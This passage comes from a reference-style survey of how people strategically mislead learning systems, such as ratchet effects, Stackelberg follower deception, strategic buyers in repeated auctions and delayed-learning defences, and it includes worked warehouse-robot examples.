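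s√(δθ_H/(θ_H−θ_L)).

Here s is the bonus the planner would pay if it knew the factory's type, and θ_H and θ_L are the productivities of the two types. If one type is twice as productive as the other and δ is 0.5, the bonus equals s. If the more productive type is 25 percent more productive and δ is 0.9, the bonus is 2.1 times s. Similar types are expensive to separate, because a productive factory has to change very little to pass as a slightly less productive one.

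Laffont and Tirole (1985), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, took this to its limit. In their model a regulator pays a firm to carry out a project in each of two periods. The regulator sees what the project costs but can't tell whether a low cost comes from natural efficiency or from hard work, and the firm's efficiency can take any value in a range. They proved that no payment scheme in the first period makes every type of firm reveal itself. The argument goes as follows:

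1. Suppose that every type did reveal itself. In the second period the regulator would then pay each firm just enough to break even.
2. A firm that pretends to be very slightly less efficient loses almost nothing in the first period, because a small step away from its best choice has only a second-order cost. In the second period, it can meet an easier target with less effort, and this gain is in direct proportion to the size of the lie. For a small enough lie, the gain is larger.
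3. The regulator could try to prevent this by paying more for low costs in the first period. But then a slightly less efficient firm would pretend to be more efficient, take the higher payment and quit before the second period.

This holds for any δ above zero. It also shows a gap in the warehouse calculation, which only allowed the worker to slow down by a fixed amount. Suppose instead that she can slow by x items an hour. Let the cost of each slow shift rise with the square of x and the later gain in proportion to x, with the same values as before (2 and 3 dollars) at 20 items. If she slows by the same amount in every learning shift, this reference's own calculation puts her best choice at

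x = 15δⁿ/(1−δⁿ).

At a δ of 0.95, 18 learning shifts make slowing by 20 items unprofitable, but she still gains by slowing by about 10. With 50 learning shifts the best slowdown is just over 1 item, and with 90 it is about 0.15. The designer can make the misreport too small to matter by adding learning shifts, but he can't eliminate it.

The regulator's other option is to use only a few broad classes. In the simplest such schemes, each class covers an unbroken range of efficiencies, and all firms in it produce at the same cost. Laffont and Tirole show that if a firm's disutility from effort e is αe²/2, the cost levels of any two classes must be at least δ/α apart, so the classes have to be coarser the more the firm cares about the future. A warehouse could similarly use three or four standard paces, so that slowing by a few items makes no difference unless a worker is close to a boundary.

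Great patience can prevent learning altogether. In *Dynamic Contracting with Limited Commitment and the Ratchet Effect*, Gerardi and Maestri study a firm and a worker who may deal with each other indefinitely. As both become very patient, the outcome depends on how likely the worker is to be productive. If he is unlikely to be productive, the firm offers a contract that both productive and unproductive workers accept, so it never learns which type he is. If he is likely to be productive, the firm fires the unproductive type at the very beginning.

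All three models assume that the party in charge can't bind itself for the future. Laffont and Tirole show that if it could, it would do best to offer the same terms twice and not use what it had learned, which would remove the ratchet effect. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners rarely do this. The planner may not be believed, a successor may not feel bound by the promise, and it is difficult to write down in advance how the terms will respond to any new information. A warehouse operator may find it easier to make a narrower promise, such as using recorded speeds to plan staff numbers but never to set an individual's pace. If workers believe that promise, g falls to nearly zero.

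The models also assume that people calculate whether a misreport pays. The order pickers studied by Abeler and colleagues had a reason to hold back but hardly did so.

### Acting as someone else

The productive factory hides by behaving exactly as an unproductive one would. Computer scientists study the same tactic in Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower then chooses his best response. The leader often has to learn the follower's preferences by watching how he responds. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) examines a follower who consistently acts as if he had someone else's preferences.

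In their example, a ranger can patrol one of two areas and a poacher attacks one of them. The poacher's payoffs depend on black-market prices, which only he knows:

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack on area 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Successful attack on area 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Caught in either area | −1 | −1 |

Against a type A poacher, the ranger should patrol area 1 three quarters of the time, which gives the poacher an expected payoff of 0. Against type B, the ranger should split the time equally between the two areas. To find out which type the poacher is, the ranger can patrol area 1 three fifths of the time and observe which area he attacks, since type A would attack area 1 and type B would attack area 2. But if a type A poacher attacks area 2 during this test, the ranger will take him for type B and split the patrols equally. The poacher can then attack area 1 for an expected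 payoff of ½×3 − ½×1 = 1.

The model leaves out what he loses during the test. He can expect 0.6 in area 1 and −0.2 in area 2, so each false attack reduces his expected payoff by 0.8. If he later gains 1 per round, then under the condition from the warehouse, honesty is best if δⁿ ≤ 0.8/1.8, or 0.44. With ten rounds of testing, δ must be at most 0.92 (this reference's calculation).

Gan and colleagues instead propose making the pretence itself unattractive. If the poacher appears to be type B, the ranger patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time. A real type B will then attack area 2, so a type A pretending to be type B has to do the same, which is worse for him than being honest. The ranger's expected payoff against type B falls only slightly, from 0 to −0.005. A leader can always find a set of responses that makes honesty best for every type and gives the leader at least as high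 a payoff as treating all types alike. Finding the best such set is hard when there are many types, but it becomes a routine linear programming problem if the leader can randomise among outcomes.

The remedy works only if the poacher keeps up his pretence after the test. If he goes back to attacking area 1 once the ranger has decided, his payoff is still nearly 1. Gan and colleagues leave this case for future work, but it is probably the usual case when a learner has a separate deployment phase.

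The follower has even more power if he can invent preferences instead of choosing from a list of known types. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example that amounts to bargaining over one unit of money. The leader decides how often to keep the money and how often to give it to the follower. He can accept this or take an outside alternative, which leaves the leader with nothing. If the alternative is worth 0.1 to him and the leader knows it, she keeps the money 90 percent of the time and he accepts. If he acts as though it were worth 1, she has to give him the money every time. His payoff rises from 0.1 to 1, and hers falls from 0.9 to 0.

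A follower can provably bring about any outcome that gives the leader at least as much as she could guarantee herself against the worst possible response, and he can efficiently compute the false preferences this requires. This is a worst case because it assumes that he knows the leader's payoffs and loses nothing by pretending while she learns. A cruder version requires much less knowledge. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025) points out that a follower who receives a series of offers can reject some good ones so that the leader improves them.

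Typical losses may be much smaller. When Gan and colleagues generated games at random, a leader who naively trusted a deceitful follower usually did nearly as well as one with a truthful follower, although the gap widened as the number of possible types increased. Deception can also help the leader. In a prisoner's dilemma, a follower who pretends to like cooperating can persuade the leader to commit to cooperating, and both end up better off. In an example from *Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (2026), the follower's manipulation partly cancels a bias in the leader's estimation method.

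### When the learner has to infer the type from noisy choices

Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* that this line of work makes lying too easy, because the follower in effect just announces a false type. In their model, a regulator pays people to make a sustainable choice, such as cycling, and pays more to those who need more persuasion. A keen cyclist gets nothing, so she has a reason to pose as a driver. But the regulator sees only her trips, so she has to cycle as rarely as a driver would, and she loses something each time she leaves her bicycle at home.

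Everyone's choices are partly random, and the regulator assigns each person to the type that best explains her trips so far. The cyclist's gain from posing as type r is the increase in the subsidies she can expect, valued at the rate at which she collects them while keeping up the act. Araldo and colleagues proved that in round t

gain ≤ R√((t−1)D/2).

R is the difference in her payoff between the highest and the lowest subsidy, again while she keeps up the act. D measures how much a single choice can reveal about which of the two types made it, and is zero if both always choose alike (formally, it is the largest Kullback–Leibler divergence between their choices at any of the subsidies on offer). If C is the least that the act can cost her in a round, it follows that lying can't pay in any round where

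t < 1 + (2/D)(C/R)².

The limit on the gain is lower when the types are harder to tell apart, because the regulator is slow to notice the imitation. The limit rises over the rounds as evidence builds up. In the ratchet models, by contrast, similar types are the hardest to keep honest, because the planner sees output exactly and even a slight imitation is completely convincing. But in this model a person also loses less by imitating a more similar type, since doing so rarely calls for a different choice. A designer therefore can't assume that people will be honest when types are hard to tell apart, and has to compare C with R and D.

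Araldo and colleagues tested the idea with travel records from London. They used 34,198 trips to estimate three types, who cycle on about 52, 4 and 4 percent of trips when there is no subsidy. The types correspond to cyclists, users of public transport and drivers, and the best subsidies for them were 0, 15 and 91 pence per cycle trip. The simulation then followed a cyclist over 18 trips, 100 times. The table shows how much she gained or lost in total compared with being honest:

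| She poses as | Regulator believes her at once | Regulator infers her type from her trips |
|---|---|---|
| A user of public transport | +£1.47 | −£2.99 |
| A driver | +£10.04 | −£2.87 |

Lying pays in one column and loses money in the other. The loss arises mainly because posing as a driver costs more than the higher subsidy adds, not because the regulator is uncertain. The published parameters imply that the pose costs a person at least 17 pence a trip (this reference's calculation). Even if the regulator were completely convinced, the higher subsidy would add less than 5 pence a trip, because someone who acts like a driver almost never cycles and so almost never collects it. She would lose money however long she kept it up, and the published long-run figure is a loss of 13 pence a trip.

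The result therefore depends on her having to keep up the pretence permanently, as Araldo and colleagues assume. They rule out forward planning as too complicated for most people, but dropping a pretence once it has worked takes little planning. Suppose the regulator stops updating after 18 trips and has classified her as a driver. She can then cycle as usual and collect 91 pence each time, which is about 55 pence a trip more than if she had been honest from the start. She would recover the £2.87 within six trips. With a cost of 16 pence and a gain of 55 pence a trip, the condition for a fixed learning phase implies that she will be honest only if her δ is at most 0.92, and a regular commuter's is probably higher. If the regulator keeps updating, her first few cycle trips will start to reveal the pretence.

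Like the cyclist who can stop pretending, the warehouse worker has to pretend only until the robot sets an easier pace. After that, she benefits from it in every shift.

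## Choosing how quickly the learner acts on what it sees

The clearest theory of how fast a learner should react comes from repeated sales, in which a seller repeatedly offers the same kind of good to the same buyer. Each time, the seller names a price and the buyer accepts or refuses. Her answer is a demonstration because it indicates whether the good is worth that much to her.

Amin and colleagues had online advertising in mind. When someone opens a web page, an exchange auctions the advertising space on it, and in some of these auctions only one advertiser bids. The price then depends entirely on the seller's minimum, and a program can set that minimum based on the advertiser's earlier answers.

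### How a buyer misleads an ordinary learner

Suppose the good is worth 0.9 to the buyer, on a scale from 0 to 1. A program could find this value by repeatedly halving the range of possible values. It first offers the good at 0.5, and if she accepts, it rules out values below 0.5 and tries 0.75. A buyer who accepts every price below her value will soon be paying about 0.9. But if she refuses the first offer, the program rules out values above 0.5 and never charges more than 0.5 again. The refusal costs her 0.4 once and saves her about 0.4 in nearly every later round. For this reason, *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* calls the halving method "too aggressive".

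More sophisticated programs have the same weakness. Many have a no-regret guarantee. Regret is the difference between what the program earned and what the best single price in hindsight would have earned, and the guarantee is that average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Amin and colleagues point out that this guarantee is of little use against a strategic buyer. If the good is worth 0.8 to her and she accepts only prices up to 0.1, the program will learn to charge 0.1, and a program that is better at minimizing regret will learn this sooner. Its regret is low because 0.1 was the best price given her answers.

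They therefore define strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what he would have earned from the best fixed price if the buyer had been truthful. For a buyer whose value v never changes, that price is v, and over T rounds

strategic regret = T × v − the seller's actual revenue.

In the example, with 10,000 rounds, this is 8,000 − 1,000 = 7,000. The buyer, who knows the algorithm, discounts later rounds, but the seller doesn't.

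### Lowering the price slowly

Amin and colleagues' first algorithm, Monotone, is for a buyer with a fixed value:

1. Start with a price of 1.
2. After each refusal, multiply the price by β, a number slightly below 1.
3. After each acceptance, keep the price the same.

The buyer only has to decide when to start accepting, because once it is worth her while to accept, it remains so. Accepting a price p from now on is worth (v−p)/(1−δ) to her in a long interaction. Refusing once more and then accepting is worth δ(v−βp)/(1−δ). She therefore starts to accept when

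p ≤ v(1−δ)/(1−βδ).

Amin and colleagues set β to √T/(1+√T), which is about 0.99 for 10,000 rounds. The seller doesn't need to know δ to do this. The table shows what happens when the good is worth 0.8 to the buyer and the seller could earn at most 8,000 (this reference's calculation):

| δ | Highest price she accepts | Refusals before that | Strategic regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 23 | 64 |
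| 0.9 | 0.73 | 32 | 750 |
| 0.99 | 0.40 | 92 | 4,033 |
| 0.999 | 0.07 | 263 | 7,289 |

Monotone works well if the buyer's effective horizon is much shorter than √T, which is 100 here. At a δ of 0.99 the horizon equals √T, and the seller loses half his revenue. At 0.999 he does no better than he did with the program that the buyer fooled by refusing every price above 0.1.

### Exploring for longer than accuracy requires

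If the good's value to the buyer changes from round to round, a single refusal reveals little. Amin and colleagues' second algorithm, Phased, assumes that each round's value comes from the same unknown distribution. It chooses from a fixed list of prices and works in phases, each twice as long as the one before:

1. In the exploration stage, it offers every price on the list equally often, in a fixed order, and counts her acceptances.
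2. In the exploitation stage, it offers only the price that brought in the most revenue during exploration, and ignores her answers.
3. It then starts the next phase with fresh counts.

The number of times the learner tries each price grows more slowly than the phase length. With ten prices and a square-root rule, a phase of 64 rounds is all exploration, one of 1,024 rounds has 320 exploration rounds, and one of 16,384 has 1,280.

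The buyer has no reason to lie during exploitation, since her answers no longer affect anything. During exploration, lies can lower the later price, but each one costs her a good purchase or saddles her with a bad one. Like the worker who slows down only in the last few shifts, she does best to lie at the end of the exploration stage. Suppose each lie costs her at least λ and no later round can gain her more than 1. If chance plays no part, the proof's argument implies that L lies can pay only if

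L ≤ ln(1+1/λ) / ln(1/δ).

With λ at 0.1, this allows at most 22 lies when δ is 0.9 and 238 when δ is 0.99, however long the exploration stage lasts. Twenty-two false answers can easily change the outcome if the seller has tried each price 32 times, but can hardly change it if he has tried each price 1,000 times. Phased therefore has to explore until even the maximum number of lies no longer matters, whereas an ordinary learner can stop once its estimate is accurate enough.

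This requires that two nearly equal prices never bring in very different revenue. Otherwise the buyer could change which one the seller chooses at almost no cost to herself, and the seller would lose a lot of revenue.

Suppose the buyer's effective horizon grows as the fourth root of T, so that it is 10 rounds when T is 10,000. The guaranteed upper bound on strategic regret then grows as T to the power of 0.75 for Monotone, and roughly as the square root of T for Phased with its exploration tuned to this case.

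### What no pricing algorithm can avoid

Amin and colleagues also proved that for every pricing algorithm there is some buyer against whom the strategic regret is at least one twelfth of her effective horizon. Over 10,000 rounds, this minimum is about 0.8 when δ is 0.9, 8 when δ is 0.99 and 833 when δ is 1. When δ is 1, the regret is at least a fixed share of the number of rounds, so the seller's average revenue never approaches what he could earn from a truthful buyer.

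The proof turns the repeated sale into a single one:

1. The buyer states a value, b. The seller simulates the whole repeated sale between his algorithm and a buyer with value b who plays her best strategy. He then draws one simulated round at random, with a probability proportional to its discount weight, and applies its price and outcome to the real buyer.
2. Her expected gain from stating b equals the discounted total she would get in the repeated sale by acting as if her value were b, divided by her effective horizon. Acting on her real value is at least as good, so it is best for her to state the truth.
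3. No truthful single sale can collect nearly the full value from every buyer. Let R be the expected revenue from a buyer with a value of 1/4. A buyer with a value of 1/2 could claim to have a value of 1/4 and gain at least R, so the seller has to leave her at least that much. If R is 1/6 or more, he falls short by at least 1/6 with the second buyer. If it is less, he falls short by more than 1/12 with the first.
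4. The strategic regret in the repeated sale is at least the effective horizon times this shortfall.

A seller who sets prices at random and never reacts to the buyer's answers gives her no reason to lie, so he soon has a good estimate of her value. Once he bases prices on that estimate, she has a reason to distort it. If she doesn't discount the future at all, he gains nothing overall by learning.

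### Faster searches with a penalty for refusing

Monotone is slow even with a truthful buyer, because it starts at the highest price and works down. *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers* proved that for every algorithm that only lowers its price until the first acceptance, strategic regret grows at least as fast as √T, even with a truthful buyer. In that paper, Mohri and Muñoz Medina instead started from a fast search and modified it to penalize the buyer for refusing.

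The fast search raises the price in steps of 1/2 until the buyer refuses. It then returns to the last price she accepted and continues in steps of 1/4, then 1/16, then 1/256. It needs at most about five such stages for 10,000 rounds. As a penalty, the seller repeats a refused price for r rounds before he lowers it, so a buyer who wants a lower price has to go without the good for all r rounds.

They proved that she then refuses a price below her value only if the difference is less than

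δʳ(1+δ) / (2(1−δ)(1−δʳ)).

With a δ of 0.9 and 50 repetitions, this is about 0.05. With 75 repetitions and a value of 0.8 over 10,000 rounds, their formula guarantees a strategic regret of at most 340, compared with the 750 that Monotone loses. To choose r this way, the seller needs an upper limit on δ. But in their simulations, the method also did far better than Monotone when neither algorithm was given δ. The simulated buyers tried a range of false values and kept the most profitable one.

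In *Reserve Pricing in Repeated Second-Price Auctions with Strategic Bidders*, Drutsa (2019) describes a refined version that also never offers less than the last price the buyer accepted. When the buyer has a fixed value and δ is below 1, this version's strategic regret grows only as log log T, and no algorithm can improve on this rate even with truthful buyers. In base 2, log log T rises from 3.7 at 10,000 rounds to 4.9 at a billion. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) shows that the rate also holds for some buyers who don't discount by the same factor every round.

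But this rate applies when δ is fixed as T grows. Patience still affects the size of the loss, and the limit of one twelfth of the effective horizon still applies.

### From prices to robots

These results assume that the learner commits to its rule and profits from what it learns at the person's expense. The warehouse operator fits these assumptions if he can promise how the robot will use recorded speeds, since a faster pace benefits him and tires the worker. A kitchen robot that shares its user's goal doesn't fit them, and slowing it down would only delay the benefit of her teaching.

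The benchmark may not carry over either. Strategic regret measures how far the seller's revenue falls short of what the good is worth to the buyer. The warehouse equivalent would be the fastest pace the worker would accept without quitting, and few operators should want a robot to aim for that. Operators can still use the same methods: testing on a schedule that doesn't depend on her behaviour, repeating a test before relaxing the pace, and making each adjustment small.

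Amin and colleagues argue that advertisers are impatient, because advertising space shown to a user who has just looked at a product quickly loses its value, and so does space booked for a film once the film is out. *Learning in repeated auctions* (Nedelec, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2021) describes a different market, in which most companies buy through intermediaries that deal with the same seller billions of times a day and can plan for the long term. When rounds are this short, δ is very close to 1, and the effective horizon may be a large share of all the rounds.

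A designer should therefore calculate δ for the actual length of the system's rounds. A person discounts the next round much less when the robot updates every second than when it updates every week.

### Waiting before using the data

*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) turns these ideas into a general method. In each round of the model, the learner acts first, for example by setting a price, a patrol schedule or a rule for classifying people, and the person then responds. The learner's action in any round depends only on what happened at least D rounds earlier.

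If all payoffs are between 0 and 1, a lie told now gains the person nothing for D rounds and at most 1 in each round after that. Its total value to her is therefore at most

δᴰ + δᴰ⁺¹ + δᴰ⁺² + … = δᴰ/(1−δ).

She will never give up more than this in the current round, so her behaviour is literal to within that tolerance. The table gives the shortest delay that achieves a given tolerance:

| δ | Delay for a tolerance of 0.1 | Delay for a tolerance of 0.01 |
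|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 rounds | 8 rounds |
| 0.9 | 44 rounds | 66 rounds |
| 0.95 | 104 rounds | 149 rounds |
| 0.99 | 688 rounds | 917 rounds |

Making the tolerance ten times stricter adds only about 2.3 effective horizons to the delay, while greater patience lengthens it much more. *Learning to Lead* (2025) uses the same method to make an agent report his type and choose his actions almost as if the current round were the only one.

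The tolerance applies to the person's payoff, and even a small payoff can change her behaviour noticeably. Suppose working 20 items an hour below her comfortable pace costs the warehouse worker 2 dollars a shift, and the cost rises with the square of the slowdown. Suppose also that a slow shift could gain her at most 3 dollars in every later shift. With a δ of 0.9 and a delay of 44 shifts, her total discounted gain is at most 29 cents, which is still enough to cover a slowdown of up to 7.6 items an hour. A delay of 66 shifts reduces this to 2.4 items an hour (this reference's calculation). A designer who needs an accurate speed therefore has to set a stricter tolerance than the payoffs alone would suggest.

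Where δ reflects the chance that she returns, a long delay also makes it likely that she will have left before the robot uses her data. If she has a one-in-ten chance of leaving after each shift, the probability that she is still there 44 shifts later is about 1 percent, so the robot will almost certainly be setting the pace for someone else. Haghtalab and colleagues allow for this, because in one reading of their model a person who leaves is replaced by another from the same population. The recipe can then produce a good standard pace for agency workers in general, but not a personal pace for each of them.

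### Getting more out of a slow learner

The simplest way to build in the delay is to run D copies of a learning algorithm and let them take turns. Each copy acts only once every D rounds, so its last result is always old enough to use. But each copy must learn separately, so the loss during learning can be up to D times as large.

Batching wastes less. The learner plans a whole batch of rounds in advance and looks at the results only when the batch is over. This isn't enough by itself, because the last response in a batch could affect the next round. Haghtalab and colleagues solve this by alternating between two copies of the learner, so that each copy's results are set aside while the other runs its batch. Alternating at most doubles the loss, whatever the length of the batch.

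The learner also has to cope with the small departures that the delay still allows. Their pricing algorithm for a buyer with a fixed value shows how:

1. Keep an interval that contains her value, at first from 0 to 1.
2. Offer the midpoint once as a test. Set the error margin at a quarter of the interval's width.
3. If she buys, raise the bottom of the interval to the test price minus the margin. If she refuses, lower the top to the test price plus the margin.
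4. Offer a safe price, slightly below the bottom of the interval, until the delay is over. Then test again.

If she buys at 0.5, the interval becomes 0.25 to 1, whereas ordinary halving would make it 0.5 to 1. The next test is at 0.625, and if she refuses, the interval becomes 0.25 to 0.8125. Each test removes a quarter of the interval instead of half. She would lose more than she could gain by lying at a price far from her real value, so she lies only at prices near it, and the margin keeps her real value inside the interval when she does.

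With δ = 0.9 and 10,000 rounds, the algorithm runs 33 tests. The wait after each test grows from 37 rounds to about 129, because finer tests need a stricter tolerance. The search takes about 2,700 rounds in total, but the seller loses much less than that suggests because the safe price keeps getting closer to the buyer's value. The seller's strategic regret grows as log T plus a term for the effective horizon, so patience adds to the loss from learning rather than multiplying it.

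In some tasks, though, a small departure by the person has a large effect on the learner. An attacker who is almost indifferent between two targets may pick either one, and the damage to the defender could differ greatly depending on which. Haghtalab and colleagues' defence algorithm therefore guards one target slightly less than the calculated optimum, which makes that target clearly the most attractive and lets the defender predict the attack.

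### When the designer doesn't know δ

A delay based on too high a δ is safe but longer than necessary, while one based on too low a δ allows lies that the learner can't tolerate. Haghtalab and colleagues avoid choosing a single delay by running several copies of the learner with different delays. The first copy acts in every second round, the second in every fourth, the third in every eighth, and so on. Each copy keeps its own range of estimates that fit the responses it has seen.

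The copies with long enough delays get nearly honest responses, so all their ranges contain the right answer. The faster copies may have wrong ranges because of dishonest responses. When the learner has to act, it starts with the slowest copy and adds faster ones as long as all the ranges overlap, then picks an estimate from the overlap. A copy with a wrong range can narrow the choice but can't move it outside the range of the slower, reliable ones. For the security problem, not knowing δ multiplies the guaranteed loss by roughly the logarithm of the number of rounds.

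Disagreement between fast and slow copies could also be a warning. If the person's preferences are stable and she behaves literally, all the copies should arrive at similar estimates. A fast copy that settles on a much lower pace than a slow one suggests that she is holding back or that her preferences have changed.

### Learners that only count

Waiting works because lying lowers the person's payoff now and raises it only later. But some learners are so predictable that the person loses nothing by deceiving them. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies count-based learners, which look only at how often the person has taken each action and ignore the order. The paper's main example is a learner that picks whichever action would have given it the highest total payoff against all the person's past actions. This rule is sensible if the person's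 actions are random draws from a fixed distribution. A pool shark exploits people who reason this way by playing badly until someone bets against him and then playing well.

They call a player non-deceptive if she announces fixed probabilities for her actions and sticks to them. Acting unpredictably doesn't count as deception. The deception bonus is how much more she can earn in total with the best sequence of actions than with the best announced probabilities.

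In one of their games, she plays a or b and the learner tries to guess which. It can also sit out for a tiny reward. In each cell, her payoff comes first:

| | Learner guesses a | Learner guesses b | Learner sits out |
|---|---|---|---|
| She plays a | −1, 1 | 1, −1 | 0, slightly above 0 |
| She plays b | 1, −1 | −1, 1 | 0, slightly above 0 |

She does best by announcing that she will play each action half the time. The learner then sits out, and she earns nothing. With any other probabilities, the learner would guess the more likely action and win on average.

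Now suppose she alternates between b and a, starting with b. In the first round the learner has no record and guesses a, the first option on its list, so she wins 1. The record then shows one b, so the learner guesses b in the second round, but she plays a and wins again. The record is now even, so the learner sits out the third round, in which she plays b. In the fourth round the learner guesses b, and she wins with a. This pattern repeats, so she wins every other round from the second on. She earns 51 over 100 rounds and 5,001 over 10,000, so the deception bonus grows in proportion to the length of the game.

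Her record contains equal numbers of a and b, just as it would if she had announced even odds and kept to them, so she deceives the learner only through the order of her moves. None of her moves lowers her payoff in the round she makes it, so even a myopic person would profit if she could predict the learner's guess. A delay wouldn't help the learner, because she could predict a guess based on older counts just as easily. The learner would do better to guess at random, which would hold her average payoff to zero.

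In another of their games, the bonus is zero:

| | Learner plays a | Learner plays b |
|---|---|---|
| She plays a | 0, 1 | 10, 0 |
| She plays b | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

She would prefer the payoff of 10, but the learner earns 1 from a and 0 from b whatever she does, so it always plays a. Her best response is to play b and earn 1 per round, and she would do just as well if she announced that she will play b. A person gains nothing by distorting a record if the learner would act the same way on any record.

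Ahmadi and colleagues proved that finding the best deception against the rule in these examples is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method works in all cases unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. The proof encodes a standard logic puzzle, in which the solver has to set true-or-false variables so that every condition on a list holds. The person has two actions for each variable, one for true and one for false, and a final action that can win her a huge prize. The payoffs are chosen so that the learner makes the move she needs for the prize only if she has set every variable exactly once and met every condition. Anyone who could find a good sequence of actions for every such game could therefore solve every such puzzle. Even getting within a constant factor of the best payoff is NP-hard, including when one player's gain is always the other's loss.

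A designer shouldn't treat this as protection, because it concerns the hardest games, which have many actions, and because a person can profit from a deception that is far from the best one. In small games, she can find the best sequence by computing the highest payoff for every possible combination of counts. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, this takes roughly a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do quickly. Ahmadi and colleagues also give a method for a person who knows only that the learner's rule belongs to a certain family with a short memory. If some action has no effect on either side's payoff, she can still get about half of the best possible payoff in the long run.

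To find out how much a player typically gains by deceiving, they generated 500 games with random payoffs for each setting. The average bonus was consistently low when the players' payoffs were unrelated and substantially larger when their interests were directly opposed. In opposed games, it also grew with the number of actions.

*Noise Shapes the Surplus* (2026) describes earlier research on contracts in which one side exploits the other's predictable learning, and reports that the exploiting side's advantage can shrink when it doesn't know how long the relationship will last. Some learning rules allow no deception bonus at all. Ahmadi and colleagues cite work by Mansour, Mohri and others that identifies which algorithms hold the other player to what she could earn by announcing her strategy. Where interests are opposed, these algorithms are a better starting point than a rule that only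 counts.

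## Using future cooperation to reward honesty

The warehouse worker's comfortable pace hardly changes, so one successful lie about it can benefit her in every later shift. Other things she knows are new each time. For example, whether today's job is urgent has little to do with whether tomorrow's will be, so the robot can't use the truth about today's job against her later. But if it catches her lying, it may stop relying on what she says, so patience makes her more honest in such cases.

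### Urgent jobs

In an example made up for this reference, a worker has one job each round and can ask a robot to help. Help is worth 3 to her if the job is urgent and 1 if it is not. Both are equally likely, and only she knows whether the job is urgent. Helping costs the robot's owner 2.2, and he wants the robot to help only when the help is worth more than it costs. Helping with an urgent job brings a net gain of 0.8, while helping with a job that can wait brings a net loss of 1.2.

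She asks for help by pressing a button marked "urgent", which doesn't reduce her payoff. Economists call such messages cheap talk. In a single round she presses the button whatever the job, so the robot learns nothing from it. Help is then worth 2 on average, less than its cost, so the robot refuses. In this example, she is honest if she presses only for urgent jobs. This differs from being "literal", or taking the best action for that round alone, because that action is to press even when the job isn't urgent.

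Now suppose the rounds continue indefinitely. The robot helps whenever she presses, until it catches her in a lie, and then never helps again. This is a trigger strategy, in which one player cooperates until the other breaks the arrangement. An honest worker gets help worth 3 half the time, or 1.5 a round on average. A lie gains her 1 now and costs her 1.5 in every later round, so honesty pays if

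1 ≤ 1.5δ/(1−δ), which means δ ≥ 0.4.

If the robot catches only a share q of lies, the condition becomes δ ≥ 1/(1+1.5q):

| Lies that the robot catches | Honesty pays if δ is at least |
|---|---|
| All | 0.40 |
| One in two | 0.57 |
| One in five | 0.77 |
| One in twenty | 0.93 |
| One in a hundred | 0.99 |

Permanent refusal is harsher than necessary. At a δ of 0.9, refusing help for one round is enough if the robot catches every lie, and five rounds are enough if it catches one in five. A short penalty is better if the robot sometimes accuses an honest worker. The owner also loses less, since he loses 0.8 for every urgent job the robot refuses.

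The risk that the relationship will end anyway limits what any penalty can achieve. *Reputation and Risk in Regimes* (2024) makes this point about governments that may fall to a revolt. Even a very patient ruler may not make a sacrifice for a future in which he may have lost power. In the example, a worker with more than a 23 percent chance of leaving after each round can't reach a δ of 0.77, however patient she is.

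A good record on small matters doesn't guarantee honesty on large ones. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, models someone who must decide whether to trust a person with uncertain motives. People become credible by consistently providing accurate and valuable information, but in some situations they benefit from exploiting that reputation. With a δ of 0.9 and a robot that catches every lie, future help is worth 13.5 to the worker, so she will lie if a single lie ever gains her more than that. If the robot catches only one lie in five, she will lie for any gain above 2.7.

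Concern for reputation can also suppress the truth. The economist Stephen Morris showed that an adviser who wants exactly what the decision maker wants may still lie to avoid looking biased. If she cares enough about her reputation, her advice conveys nothing. A robot that takes frequent urgent calls as a sign of exaggeration could similarly lead a worker who happens to have a run of urgent jobs to understate their urgency.

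### Making the threat credible

The trigger strategy fails if both sides know which round is the last. Suppose the worker's contract ends after 30 rounds. In round 30 she has no later help to lose, so she presses the button whatever the job, and the robot refuses. She therefore has nothing to lose in round 29 either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games* (Milchtaich and Weiss, 2002) states the general result that when games like the prisoner's dilemma are repeated a finite number of times, players never cooperate in equilibrium. The paper explores an exception, in which cooperating gradually makes the players less inclined to defect.

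The robot can prevent this by committing to help until it catches a lie, even in the last round. If it catches every lie, a worker with a δ of 0.9 lies only in round 30, and the expected net gain over the 30 rounds is 29 × 0.4 − 0.2 = 11.4, compared with nothing if the arrangement unravels. If it catches one lie in five, she lies in the last four rounds. By contrast, when the pace was fixed and the robot kept updating, the last few demonstrations were the ones the operator could trust.

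Even if the relationship has no known end, the two sides may reconsider the penalty, because once the robot has caught a lie, refusing all help leaves both worse off than a fresh start would. If the worker expects the owner to relent, the threat doesn't deter her.

Kivinen and Kuzmics (2025), in *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk*, study this problem for an adviser and a decision maker who face a new, unrelated decision in every round. By the folk theorem, patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than the other could hold them down to, including one where the adviser is completely honest and the decision maker takes full advantage of it. But Kivinen and Kuzmics consider only arrangements in which the two would never both prefer to switch from the current phase to another phase of the same arrangement, such as from a penalty to normal cooperation. They prove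 that under any such arrangement the decision maker falls short of his best outcome by at least a fixed amount, whatever δ is. The proof assumes that the two disagree about some decisions and that a different action is best for the decision maker in each situation. In the main model, both also see each other's full strategy after every round.

In one of their examples, a salesperson knows whether each item is good or poor and wants to sell it either way. If two thirds of the items are poor, the range of outcomes they derive implies that the customer has to buy more than a quarter of the items that the salesperson admits are poor. The penalty for lying is milder than in the trigger strategy, because the customer keeps listening but sometimes declines even an item that the salesperson recommends. In the urgent jobs example, the same conditions require the robot to help with more than one in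 seven of the jobs that the worker admits can wait (this reference's calculation). Helping with those jobs lowers the net gain from 0.4 a round to about 0.31.

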